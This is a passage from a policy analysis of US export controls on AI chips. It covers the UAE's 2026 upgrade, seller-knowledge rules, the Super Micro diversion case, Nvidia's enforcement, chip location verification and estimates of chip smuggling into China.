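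Moving the UAE to A:5 would by itself have removed the chip licence requirement for the whole country because, apart from the headquarters test, BIS had been enforcing it only for certain country groups, including D:4. To avoid opening the market to every trading company in Dubai, BIS kept the requirement for the UAE and exempted a list of approved recipients. The table follows the rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026).

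| Recipient in the UAE | AI chips | Other goods under STA | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | No licence | Yes | Excludes state-owned companies and contractors |
| G42 and Core42 | No licence | No | Expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS decides otherwise |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | No licence | Yes | No expiry date |
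| MGX, a state-backed investment firm | Licence, with a promise of favourable review | No | Promise covers semiconductors and servers |
| Other companies | Licence | No | May apply for approved status |

G42 and Core42 are expected to become American companies by the April deadline. If they don't, they will have to apply to keep their status. The Commerce Secretary has 30 days to decide on any new applicant, after consulting the Secretary of State and the national security adviser.

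The ultimate consignee and every end user must be on the approved list, but the purchaser and the intermediate consignee need not be. So a little-known trading company in Dubai can still buy servers for G42 or store them in transit. G42 would presumably notice if an expensive order failed to arrive, but it might not notice an order that someone else placed in its name. The seller therefore still has to confirm the sale with G42. The law firm Skadden's guide *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (2026) advises exporters to keep checking for prohibited parties and uses, and to keep records.

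Approval also does not override separate American restrictions on particular users and uses. One of these is the November control on rented computing power. Under that control, a supplier should still need a licence if it knows that G42 will use the chips to give Chinese companies more computing power than it allows.

The July rule sets no limit on the number of chips and requires no regular reports on where they are. BIS expects about 50 fewer licence applications a year, which it says will save applicants $950 in total. A single application can cover a very large order, so BIS may lose a lot of information. Experts cited by the Wall Street Journal thought the easier access to chips could be worth billions of dollars, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war*.

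### Commerce's reasons

BIS's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) credits the UAE with supporting American security interests, including Operation Epic Fury, the US-Israeli strikes on Iran. The United States had already named the UAE a Major Defense Partner in September 2024. BIS also cites the UAE's commitment to preventing diversion and its promise to match its domestic AI investments with investments in American AI infrastructure. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Eases Export Controls on the UAE* (2026), another law firm's summary, says the chip approvals are subject to that promise.

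The rule adds that the UAE is a major trading partner and a regional leader in controlling strategic trade, and that a BIS export control officer there works with the local authorities. The rule gives no figures for inspections, seizures or prosecutions.

### The case that safeguards earned the upgrade

On a favourable reading, the United States gave the UAE easier access to chips in return for safeguards it could check. Arnold & Porter's *Moving up the Country Ladder* (2026) says the old classification treated a close security partner like a serious diversion risk, and that BIS now recognises the UAE as a "trusted node" in the supply chain. The Emirati minister Saeed Al Hajeri said the change recognised the country's export controls and compliance (Varghese, *UAE gets easier access to US AI chips*). Core42's chief executive said the change would strengthen AI security (Combs, *US decision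 to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*, 2026).

These people all have an interest in the decision, but the rule's design partly supports them. BIS approved named recipients rather than the whole country, and gave the two Emirati companies less than nine months. A few large data centres are also easier to watch than hundreds of small buyers. An American officer who visits the same site regularly could learn more than a licensing officer who reads one application before the servers are shipped.

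There is little public evidence that this is happening, however. G42 announced its safeguards when it still needed licences, the July rule does not mention them, and nobody has published an independent audit. The safeguards may still apply under an unpublished agreement between the two governments, but a licence condition would be clearer and easier to enforce.

Turning G42 into an American company would give American investigators more power over it, but they would still need Emirati consent to inspect the servers in Abu Dhabi. How useful this would be depends on who would really run the company. The Jerusalem Post, citing the Wall Street Journal, says American investors would own most of it under the plan.

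The UAE also has its own export control law to enforce. Applicants for an export or re-export permit must identify the recipient and the purpose, according to Morgan Lewis' *Overview of the UAE's Export Control Regime* (2020). But the UAE has no publicly known permit aimed at AI chips like the one Malaysia introduced in 2025.

### The case that politics earned it

Critics think the United States was rewarding an ally. *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2026) found it unclear what Washington got in return. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, told the Wall Street Journal that the UAE's help over Iran did not prove it had "the capability to keep a data center secure".

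The timing supports the critics, since Emirati officials had lobbied for chips for years and went directly to the White House after the strikes on Iran began. They pointed to India, which had gained better trade treatment after becoming a major defence partner in 2016. But India already belonged to three of the four main export control regimes when it joined group A:5 in 2018, while the UAE belongs to none.

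BIS also upgraded the UAE before it had solved its oldest diversion problem, trade with Iran. The Treasury was still listing UAE-based entities over Iran, and the UAE suspended trade with Iran only in August, a month after the upgrade. A country that is poor at stopping trade with Iran can still be a safe place for AI servers, since different companies and officials are involved. But an agency judging mainly by enforcement would have had good reason to wait.

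Some critics suspect private financial motives. MGX made a $2 billion investment using a digital currency issued by a company affiliated with the Trump family, according to CNBC's *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren called for the Commerce Secretary to testify about the rule. The White House denies any conflict of interest, and the investment does not show that anyone traded it for chips. But the suspicion is harder to dismiss because BIS promised one named firm a favourable review without explaining why.

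The critics account more convincingly for the upgrade's July 2026 timing, since BIS gives the war as a reason and points to no new evidence about diversion. The favourable reading better explains the upgrade's form, because a simple political reward would not have needed an approved list or an expiry date for the UAE's most important AI company.

### Malaysia and Singapore four months later

Most companies in the UAE, including ordinary Dubai trading companies, now need an American licence for AI chips, as do most companies in Malaysia and Singapore. The July rule is stricter than the November rule in one respect. An American company in the UAE must be on the list to avoid needing a licence, while the exclusion in the November rule, as Morrison Foerster describe it, does not depend on a list.

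The United States allows the UAE's government and its leading AI company to receive chips without a licence, but gives no equivalent exemption to any ministry or company in Malaysia or Singapore.

The known cases explain much of this. Singapore has had the Aperia prosecutions and Malaysia has had the airport seizures, while the UAE has had no comparable public case. General measures of enforcement explain less, since the Peddling Peril Index ranks Singapore far above the UAE, and Malaysia only slightly below the UAE.

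Alliances in general don't explain the UAE's status either. Singapore hosts American warships, and the United States has designated Thailand and Brazil as major non-NATO allies, yet all three are on the November list. If politics decided the UAE's status, the main factors were probably its recent help in a war and its large investments, which few other hubs can offer.

In response to the November rule, a Singapore government spokesperson called the country a "trusted international business hub" with a strong rule of law (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*). The ministries responsible said they were studying the details (AsiaOne, 2026, *US chip export control*).

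### What other hubs may learn from it

If other governments believe that safeguards earned the UAE its access, they have a reason to adopt similar ones. Malaysia could register its AI servers and propose a short list of data-centre operators that accept regular inspections. Singapore could offer the same in its talks about letting American officials do their own enforcement. Both would expect exemptions for their best operators in return.

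If other hub governments believe that the war and the investments won the UAE easier access to chips, they have less reason to spend money on customs work. Rich governments would offer investments instead, and those with useful bases or armed forces would offer military help. Malaysia, which trades heavily with China and avoids military alliances, might decide that it cannot compete and buy more Chinese chips. This is a real risk for Washington, because Chinese suppliers made their offers to the Gulf after the 2023 restrictions.

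Singapore and Malaysia have so far continued their investigations, and Malaysia has asked Washington for the names of chip importers. Both governments would probably do this whether they hoped better enforcement would help them or only wanted to avoid harsher American measures, so their actions are weak evidence of how they interpret the UAE's upgrade.

The April 2027 deadline will provide better evidence. BIS could publish what its officers found in the data centres before renewing G42's approval, and offer the same terms to operators elsewhere. It could also renew the approval without explanation, even if G42 had not become an American company. In that case, other hubs would have little reason to think that inspections mattered.

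## What sellers are expected to know

BIS approved G42 by name, but most orders for AI servers come from companies that no official has examined. The seller deals with these companies first, so national and American export controls depend heavily on what the seller knew. A catch-all control applies to exporters who know or suspect that their goods will be put to a forbidden use. Morrison Foerster explains that BIS's November rule on rented computing power also depends on the supplier's "knowledge" at the time of the transaction.

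### What counts as knowledge

The US export regulations define *knowledge* more broadly than everyday speech does. It includes being certain, or practically certain, that something is true or will happen, and also being aware of a high probability that it is or will. Officials can infer that awareness if a seller consciously disregarded facts it had or deliberately avoided learning the facts, which lawyers call *wilful blindness*.

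A dealer with an email naming a data centre in Shenzhen as the destination has actual knowledge of the diversion. Without such an email, the dealer may still be aware of a high probability of diversion if the buyer in Kuala Lumpur wants Chinese power plugs and refuses to name a site. A dealer who tells sales staff never to ask where servers are going is wilfully blind. Carelessness does not in principle count as knowledge, but a careless seller's records can look very similar to those of a seller who chose not to find out.

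To send someone to prison, US prosecutors must also prove that the person broke the law wilfully, which roughly means knowing the conduct was illegal. Written messages often provide the best evidence. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* by Gerut (2026) describes a case in which one business partner allegedly sent another a draft pitch about moving Nvidia chips to China. The other partner replied 28 minutes later, "DO NOT MENTION ANYTHING ABOUT CHINA."

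BIS can usually impose a civil penalty without showing what the seller knew if the goods needed a licence and the seller didn't have one. The fine can be up to twice the value of the transaction. In February 2026 BIS announced a $252 million penalty, double the value of the goods, against Applied Materials for sending $126 million of chipmaking equipment to China through a Korean subsidiary.

What a seller knows matters less for direct sales to Malaysia or Singapore than it did before November, because most buyers there now need a licence anyway. It matters most for rented computing power, where the licence requirement depends on what the supplier knows about the data centre's customers.

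### The warning signs for AI chips

Under BIS's general advice, sellers may accept what a customer tells them unless there is a warning sign, or "red flag". A seller that notices one has to ask questions, and should stop the sale or go to BIS if the answers don't resolve the doubt.

On 13 May 2025, the day it announced it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS published guidance on warning signs specific to AI chips. They include a buyer founded outside the main supplier states after the first chip controls of October 2022, a buyer with little online presence, and a delivery address that makes no sense for AI servers. BIS also warned about payments from companies or countries that do not appear in the paperwork, buyers who won't say who will use the chips or where their parent company is based, and data centres whose operators cannot show that the site has the power, cooling and space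 to run the chips.

Some of these signs also fit honest companies, since many AI cloud businesses were founded after the October 2022 controls. A smuggler can also hide some signs, for example by paying for a better website. Access to enough electricity is much harder to fake. A server with eight H100s can draw about ten kilowatts, so the 917 servers in Singapore's Aperia case would have needed more than nine megawatts if they were of that type. A seller can ask to see the buyer's contract with the power company and call the company to confirm it.

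### Where the buyer's lie is the offence

In Singapore's fraud cases, prosecutors must show that the buyer knew a statement to the seller was, or might be, untrue. The seller is the victim in these cases, but may be a suspect under US export law.

Super Micro is one of the suppliers that the Aperia defendants allegedly deceived, but American prosecutors accuse one of its co-founders of helping a customer in Southeast Asia deceive the company's compliance staff. The American announcement did not name that customer, so the two cases may concern different sales. Still, a defence lawyer in Singapore could reasonably ask who at a supplier believed the buyer's story, because a seller's knowledge of the truth strengthens the American case but may weaken a Singaporean fraud case.

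### Who knows enough?

SCOPE, the Malaysian company that made centrifuge parts for Khan's network, said it received drawings of the parts but never learned who would use them. Under the American definition, a customer who takes back every drawing gives a machine shop a reason to ask questions. But secrecy alone doesn't show a high probability that the parts are for enrichment, because firms with ordinary trade secrets do the same. The shop would be in a much worse position if it had asked, received no answer and carried on.

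Chip factories can have the same problem. In October 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei AI accelerator and found a chip made by TSMC, although US rules had restricted TSMC's sales to Huawei since 2020. According to press reports, the chip matched one TSMC had made for Sophgo, a Chinese designer, which denied doing business with Huawei. TSMC had the complete design, so it was better placed than SCOPE to work out what the part did, but the design did not identify the final customer. A factory now gains little by not asking, because BIS presumes that certain advanced chips are for AI data centres.

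A server builder may sell to a customer that passes an audit and then moves the machines. The builder did not know about the move when it made the sale, and the audit is good evidence that it tried to find out. Once it knows the machines were exported illegally, US rules forbid it to service, finance or otherwise deal with them, and another sale to the same customer would be hard to explain. The builder therefore has a reason to avoid a second audit, which might lose it a large account and reveal something it would have to act on.

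A distributor three sales away from the user may know only the company it sells to. If that company has a plausible business and shows no warning signs, the distributor has probably done what the law requires, even if the servers end up in China. Each extra reseller makes it easier for everyone further up the chain to say honestly that they didn't know where the servers were going. The last reseller may well know enough to be guilty, but it is likely to be the smallest company in the chain and the hardest for American investigators to reach.

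### The Super Micro case

In March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York charged three people in the largest of these cases: Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member of Super Micro; a manager in its Taiwan office; and an outside broker. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* says a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025 at the defendants' direction. The buyer allegedly posed as the end user, had the servers repackaged in unmarked boxes and sent many of them to China.

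The $2.5 billion is the value of what the company bought. Prosecutors allege that at least $510 million worth of servers reached China between late April and mid-May 2025, but they have not said that everything the company bought went there.

In December the Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) announced charges against a fourth person, Shuwei "Sam" Shao. It alleged that the diversion was partly on behalf of Megaspeed, the Singapore company that BIS had put on the Entity List two weeks earlier, and Megaspeed's customers. PBS News' *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips* (2026) describes Shao as a Chinese electronics executive.

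| Person | Role, according to prosecutors or press reports | Latest reported position |
|---|---|---|
| Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw | Co-founder, board member and senior vice president of Super Micro | Pleaded not guilty in April |
| Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang | Manager in Super Micro's Taiwan office | Fugitive when charged in March |
| Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun | Outside broker | Pleaded guilty in October |
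| Shuwei "Sam" Shao | Executive working on behalf of Megaspeed | Charges announced on 8 December |

Sun pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracies to violate US export controls and to smuggle goods, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). His plea is strong evidence that there was a scheme, but it does not prove what Liaw did or knew.

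Super Micro pointed out on the day of the arrests that it is not a defendant (*Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office*, 2026). It also said that the alleged conduct broke its policies and that it was cooperating with investigators (The Washington Times, 2026). Gerut wrote in May that an internal investigation was under way.

Prosecutors say the defendants used thousands of non-working replicas to get past inspections. When Super Micro's auditors visited a warehouse in August 2025, the replicas allegedly stood in for servers that had already gone to China. The defendants allegedly tried the same thing before a later Commerce Department inspection. An inspector who counts machines and reads their labels learns little if the buyer knows the date and controls the building. Surprise visits and switching on a random sample of the servers would help.

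But better inspections would not solve the other problem the indictment alleges, that people inside the seller were helping the buyer. American courts can often treat what employees do in their jobs as the company's own conduct, if they do it at least partly for the company's benefit. Prosecutors have so far described Super Micro's compliance staff as victims of the deception. If they are right, a member of the board knew where the servers were going while the people responsible for checking did not. It is then hard to say what the company itself knew, although it earned revenue from the sales.

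### Nvidia as an enforcer

Nvidia can often do more about a suspicious buyer than the server builder can, because Nvidia decides who gets its chips. The company says its export-control staff evaluate potential sales and look for warning signs.

Nvidia caps its cloud partners' Chinese business at 49 percent, which is much looser than the November rule for a large operator. If Chinese customers' share of an operator's chips matched their share of its business, an operator with more than about 1,550 H100s could comply with the cap and still exceed the government's limit of about 760.

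In July 2026, the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had halved its list of Asian buyers and was checking customers more closely in Singapore, Malaysia and Japan (Zawya, *Nvidia halves Asia buyer list in China chip crackdown, FT reports*). In November, Nvidia asked the manufacturers it works with to halt deliveries of Nvidia-based servers to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, according to a Financial Times report summarised in The Straits Times' *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (2026). Dell and Super Micro told buyers that Nvidia would not let their orders ship. It was unclear whether the halt would be temporary.

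The American rule that took effect a week earlier requires licences for those countries but does not ban sales. Nvidia's halt was reportedly broader, and it needed no agreement from the four governments.

#### What Jensen Huang told the Senate

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) calls this his first acknowledgement of the smuggling. The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026) reports that he blamed a "very complicated" supply chain. In May, an Nvidia spokesperson had told Gerut that the enforcement mechanisms were "rigorous and effective". The company had removed Huang and then reinstated him in late November, after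 reports about his private life that included an undisclosed relationship with Alice Huang, the former Megaspeed executive.

The written testimony is more careful. In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang said he believed Nvidia had never supplied restricted chips to a buyer it thought was sending them on to China or planned to. He also said he had not believed this of Megaspeed. Even if both statements are true, they don't settle the legal question, because under US rules a seller can have knowledge without believing that a customer is a smuggler, if it is aware of a high probability of smuggling or has avoided finding out.

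Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, listed several changes at the company, including a chief compliance officer, a vice president of global intelligence and a board committee on national security and export controls. He said no company could stop smuggling alone. Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, asked whether companies could be trusted with such technology "without perpetual oversight", according to Hendrix (2026), *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*. Elizabeth Warren, the Senate committee's senior Democrat, accused Huang of increasing profits by putting national security at risk and asked why the government had let him.

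#### Can a seller police its own customers?

Nvidia has commercial information that BIS lacks. It knows roughly how many chips each large buyer wants and can compare the order with the buyer's data centres. Buyers also come back to it for spare parts, technical help and the next generation of chips. It can refuse a sale that seems odd without having to prove anything in court, and it can do this in Johor as well as in California.

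Seller checks have also stopped large orders. Gerut describes a group's alleged attempt in October 2023 to buy 750 servers for $170 million through false buyers in Thailand. Of these servers, 600 contained chips that needed a licence for export to China. An unnamed company's compliance controls stopped the purchase. The group then tried to order another 500 servers, but that deal also failed.

Smugglers pay for their chips, so a seller that questions its buyers closely may lose revenue that quarter, while the harm from diversion falls mostly on other people. Megaspeed reportedly bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips. Senators also had reason to ask whether Jensen Huang's relationship with Alice Huang affected how Nvidia treated Megaspeed. Jensen Huang said he had never given her confidential information, and no inquiry has found that he did.

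Nvidia's record suggests that it acts quickly once the government is watching. It stopped selling to Megaspeed a month after investigators asked for its records, long before BIS listed the company, and it halted shipments to Southeast Asia within days of the new rule. That is useful, but it still depends on oversight by BIS. A private blacklist can also be unfair. An honest data-centre company in Bangkok that loses its supply may never learn why, and it cannot ask any court or agency to review Nvidia's decision.

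### Measuring where a chip is

End-user certificates, audits and customer questionnaires depend partly on what people say. Location verification would replace some of those statements with a measurement. A computer at a known place sends a random number over the internet to the chip, which signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back. The computer measures how long the reply took.

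No signal travels faster than light, so the time sets a maximum distance:

distance ≤ signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light travels about 200,000 kilometres a second in optical fibre, so each millisecond of round-trip time allows at most 100 kilometres of distance. If a chip answers a computer in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away by fibre. Even at the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300,000 kilometres a second, the limit would be 1,500 kilometres. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so the chip cannot be there.

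A slow reply does not show where a chip is, because the chip could be in Shenzhen or in Johor behind a congested network. Operators can add delay but cannot remove the minimum travel time, so the test can show that a chip is near the computer but not that it is far away. An operator whose chips reply slowly would have to prove their location in some other way, such as a visit.

The computer also has to be in a suitable place. If it is in Hanoi, a reply after two milliseconds could come from up to 200 kilometres away, an area that includes part of southern China. Using several computers in different places would narrow the area. The result also depends on the secret key staying in the chip, because another device near the computer could use a copied key to answer instead. A chip that is switched off or disconnected from the internet does not reply.

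Even a perfect location check would not show who is using the chip. If a Beijing company rented a server in Johor, the server would still pass. Location verification would help against the physical smuggling alleged in the Super Micro case, because the replicas could not have signed replies to the check, but it would do little against illegal rentals.

Jensen Huang told the Senate that Nvidia had developed and deployed technology called Fleet Intelligence to help detect and prevent smuggling. When Nvidia described its monitoring software a year earlier, customers could choose whether to install it. Smugglers have no reason to install optional monitoring software, so it is mainly useful to honest operators who want to prove where their chips are.

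If Nvidia received a location report that placed a customer's chips in Shenzhen, it could no longer say it did not know they were there. That would help enforcement, but it may make sellers less keen to collect the data.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would make some form of verification compulsory. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. The text quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) would give the Commerce Department up to a year after the bill became law to require a "chip security mechanism" for covered chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to allow reliable checks for illegal diversion, as far as practicable.

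The bill allows alternatives to timing signals. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists inspections and company attestations, and Rehman, a blogger who claims no legal expertise, notes that the department would choose among the options. The bill calls for "periodic" inspections, but Rehman objects that they should be random or at very short notice. The objection is sensible, given what the Super Micro defendants allegedly did before a planned audit. If the department chose scheduled audits and signed statements, the new law would mostly repeat checks that smugglers already know how to prepare for.

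Chip companies have disagreed about whether tracking would work. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, opposed the bill in March and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately said they could track the chips. Newsroom America reports that they never put this in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to a request for comment. Foster wants the bill to pass, so his account is not neutral, but the timing method needs little new physics or hardware beyond a protected key.

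In July, lawmakers moved to add three chip measures to the annual defence bill. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported China's objection. Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, gave it on 3 December, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). On 4 December, the text of the defence bill was still to come, and the Chip Security Act was not yet law.

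## How much gets through, and how much matters

Nobody has counted the AI chips smuggled into China. The law does not yet require chips to report their location, smugglers file false paperwork or none, and American investigators can't search Chinese data centres. The published figures are therefore estimates or partial counts, and they vary widely. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, puts the total through 2025 at 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents, with a median of 660,000. CNAS estimated a median of 140,000 chips for 2024 alone. C4ADS (2026), a Washington organisation that traces illicit networks through public records, found 50 shipments worth about $13.4 million.

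An *H100-equivalent* is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, used as a unit for measuring AI computing power. Epoch AI converts other chips by dividing their speed on 8-bit numbers by the H100's, so an A100 counts as about a third of an H100 and a B200 as about two and a half.

### Epoch AI's model

Epoch AI made two estimates of how many chips are smuggled into China. One uses evidence of chips leaving legitimate sellers outside the country, and the other uses evidence of people selling them inside it. Nearly every smuggled chip has to pass through both stages, so the two results should roughly agree.

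Epoch AI based the first estimate on alleged cases from 2024 and 2025 found in indictments and news reports, excluding attempts it knew had failed. The cases total about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and two of them, Super Micro and Megaspeed, account for nearly 90%.

Both of the large figures are uncertain. Epoch AI got 141,000 for Super Micro by converting the full $2.5 billion worth of servers in the case. At the same rate, the $510 million worth that prosecutors specifically say reached China would be about 29,000, although the indictment also says that most of the servers went there. Megaspeed reportedly imported at least 136,000 graphics processors, and Nvidia found the equivalent of about 86,000 at its sites. The Megaspeed figure is the remaining 50,000, some of which may have been in storage or on their way to a data centre. Epoch AI treated the two cases as separate, but American prosecutors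 have since alleged that the Super Micro diversion was partly on Megaspeed's behalf, so Epoch AI may have counted some chips twice.

Epoch AI allows for much of this. It assumes that between half and all of the Super Micro servers reached China, and between none and all of the missing Megaspeed chips. It then reduces the total by about a fifth for inaccurate reporting, and divides by the share of smuggling that it thinks investigators and journalists have detected, with a median of 25 percent. A rough version of the calculation, using the middle of each range, is:

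190,000 × 0.8 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 610,000

Epoch AI's simulation, which repeatedly draws its inputs at random, gives a median diversion estimate of about 530,000, with a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. The rough calculation gives nearly the same range if only the detection rate changes, from 1.5 million at a rate of 10 percent to 190,000 at 80 percent. Almost all of the uncertainty could therefore come from the detection rate, which nobody has measured.

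Epoch AI based its detection rate partly on studies of tax evasion (25 percent) and corporate fraud (33 percent). It argues that smuggling is easier to detect than to intercept, because catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier deals. But at a rate of 25 percent, undetected smuggling would be three times as large as detected smuggling, which would require several more schemes the size of Super Micro's or many small ones. Large schemes are probably easier to find, so the true rate by volume could be well above 25 percent.

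The second estimate multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each sells in a year. Epoch AI assumes 38 to 150 sellers in 2024 and 20 to 200 in 2025, most of them selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. It also adds chips for buyers who arrange their own smuggling. The median estimate is about 700,000, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

Epoch AI then averages random draws from the two estimates, giving more weight to the first. This produces the headline figure of 660,000 and a narrower range than either estimate. The narrower range is justified only if the two estimates are wrong for different reasons, but they rely partly on the same news stories.

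### CNAS's simulation

CNAS used a similar method for 2024, and Epoch AI borrowed its assumptions about sellers. In the first of its two smuggling routes, 38 to 150 vendors each sell between 17 and 1,000 chips a month. If 75 vendors each sell 130 chips a month, which are typical values, the total is about 117,000 chips a year, not far from CNAS's median.

The CNAS estimate depends heavily on a few large sellers. In the news reports that CNAS collected, the average vendor sold about 200 chips a year, so seventy such vendors would have sold only 14,000. CNAS assumed much higher volumes because the same reports described single orders of 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800 chips. That assumption is reasonable, but it raised the estimate roughly tenfold on the basis of a handful of anecdotes.

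The second route uses cloud companies as fronts. CNAS assumed that between one and ten of them might each buy 10,000 to 100,000 chips and divert at least 40 percent. It gave this route a 20 percent chance of being in use in 2024, which will look low if the allegations against Megaspeed are true. CNAS also warned that it had focused on how smuggling could succeed and had probably underestimated how hard it would be.

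As a separate check, CNAS searched three Chinese websites and found 57 listings for restricted servers and 75 for individual cards. Listings that gave stock averaged 1,200 chips for servers and 400 for cards. Applied to all the listings, those averages imply about 100,000 chips. CNAS calls these data patchy and probably unreliable. Sellers can advertise chips that don't exist or that another seller has already listed.

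Researchers' estimates of chip smuggling have risen sharply as evidence has accumulated. In 2023, Grunewald and Aird's *AI chip smuggling into China* forecast that smugglers who made a serious effort could move 5,500 chips in 2025, with a range of 150 to 200,000. Epoch AI's median estimate for 2025 is 280,000 chips, above the top of that range. The early forecast was probably too low, since the alleged cases from 2024 and 2025 add up to about 157,000 chips.

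### Counting from trade and procurement records

C4ADS searched trade records for shipments that named restricted Nvidia chips and found 50, which went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. The average shipment was worth $268,000, less than one server with eight H100s would cost at $50,000 a chip, the price in the order CNAS described. A similar search by AEOW/INPACT (2025) found six shipments worth $642,060.

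C4ADS also found that Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. According to C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026), buyers often include such chips in large orders for many products, so even these contracts are easy to miss.

A documented shipment is much better evidence than a vendor's boast, but this method finds only the least careful smugglers. Searching export forms for "H100" misses a shipment labeled "toys". It would also have missed the servers seized in Malaysia in October, because their papers described them as electric components. Broader trade statistics don't help much. Tom's Hardware notes that the Taiwanese figures it used put cheap laptops and AI servers under the same customs heading.

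C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the true volume, and other evidence supports this. In written testimony to the House science committee, Allen cited interviews by The Information, a technology news site, with people in eight smuggling networks. Each network provided evidence of H100 deals worth more than $100 million. Together they would have sold over $800 million worth, or 16,000 chips at $50,000 each, about sixty times as much as C4ADS found.

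### Why the results are so far apart

The table adds an estimate from ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published by a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy.

| Source | Method | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Model based on alleged cases and the Chinese resale market | Through 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents (290,000 to 1.6 million) |
| ChinaTalk | CNAS's estimate for 2024, plus a new simulation for 2025 | Through 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents (about 194,000 to 1.3 million) |
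| CNAS | Model based on sellers and cloud-company fronts | 2024 | 140,000 chips (10,000 to several hundred thousand) |
| C4ADS | Count of shipments in trade records | 2023 to 2025 | 50 shipments, $13.4 million |
| C4ADS | Count of chips in procurement records | July 2025 to January 2026 | 56 chips, $1.7 million |

Epoch AI and CNAS disagree much less than their headline figures suggest. For 2024, Epoch AI's median estimate is 169,000 chips, about a fifth more than CNAS's. Most of the rest of the gap between the headline figures arises because Epoch AI includes 2025 and gives extra weight to newer, faster chips.

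But the agreement among the three models is weak evidence that they are right, because the two later models build on CNAS's work. If CNAS misjudged how much a typical vendor sells, the others are wrong too. The models are also sensitive to single events. The Super Micro indictment raised ChinaTalk's median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000.

The models' estimates are higher than C4ADS's count mostly because they try to cover all smuggling, including chips that don't appear in the smugglers' own records. The public evidence strongly supports a total in the tens of thousands of chips. A total in the hundreds of thousands is likely, but it requires most of the Super Micro and Megaspeed allegations to be true or a lot of smuggling to be still undetected. The exact median of 660,000 deserves little confidence.

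### Comparing the Asian cases with the total

Malaysian customs seized 30 servers at the airport in October 2026, and the latest charges in Singapore's Aperia case concern 917. If each server held eight H100s, the calculation is:

30 × 8 = 240 chips, or 0.04 percent of Epoch AI's median

917 × 8 = 7,336 chips, or 1.1 percent

The number and type of chips are both assumptions. *Malaysia seized $12 million in AI servers* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that Malaysian officials had not identified the chips' manufacturer, and investigators in Singapore have said only that the servers may have contained Nvidia chips. If the Malaysian servers held B200s, they would count as about 600 H100s, still less than 0.1 percent. If the Singapore servers held A100s, their share would fall to about 0.35 percent. Epoch AI lists Aperia at about 10,000 chips, apparently by dividing the alleged $250 million in sales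 by $25,000 a chip, but it made that estimate before the police disclosed the number of servers.

Malaysia's larger seizure in June makes little difference. The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026) valued the 72 servers at 52.9 million ringgit. If every server held eight chips, the two seizures together would come to 816 chips, or 0.12 percent. But each June server was worth less than half as much as an October one, so the June servers may have held fewer or cheaper chips.

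The dates don't match either. The Singapore servers changed hands between May 2024 and February 2025, within Epoch AI's period, according to police cited in EconoTimes' *Singapore Charges Shi Bingzhe and Two Firms in 917-Server Case* (2026). The Malaysian seizures came after that period and would be better compared with the total for 2026, which Epoch AI has not estimated. If smuggling continued at its median rate for 2025, 480,000 H100-equivalents a year, the October seizure stopped about four and a half hours' worth of smuggled chips.

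Neither percentage measures how good a country is at catching smugglers. The Malaysian servers never reached their destination, while the Singapore ones had allegedly been passed on before anyone was charged. Much of the estimated total never passed through either country. Seizures can also deter other smugglers, an effect that a count of confiscated chips leaves out. Still, Malaysia would need to stop far more servers before its seizures noticeably reduced China's supply.

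### One working plant or a share of the total

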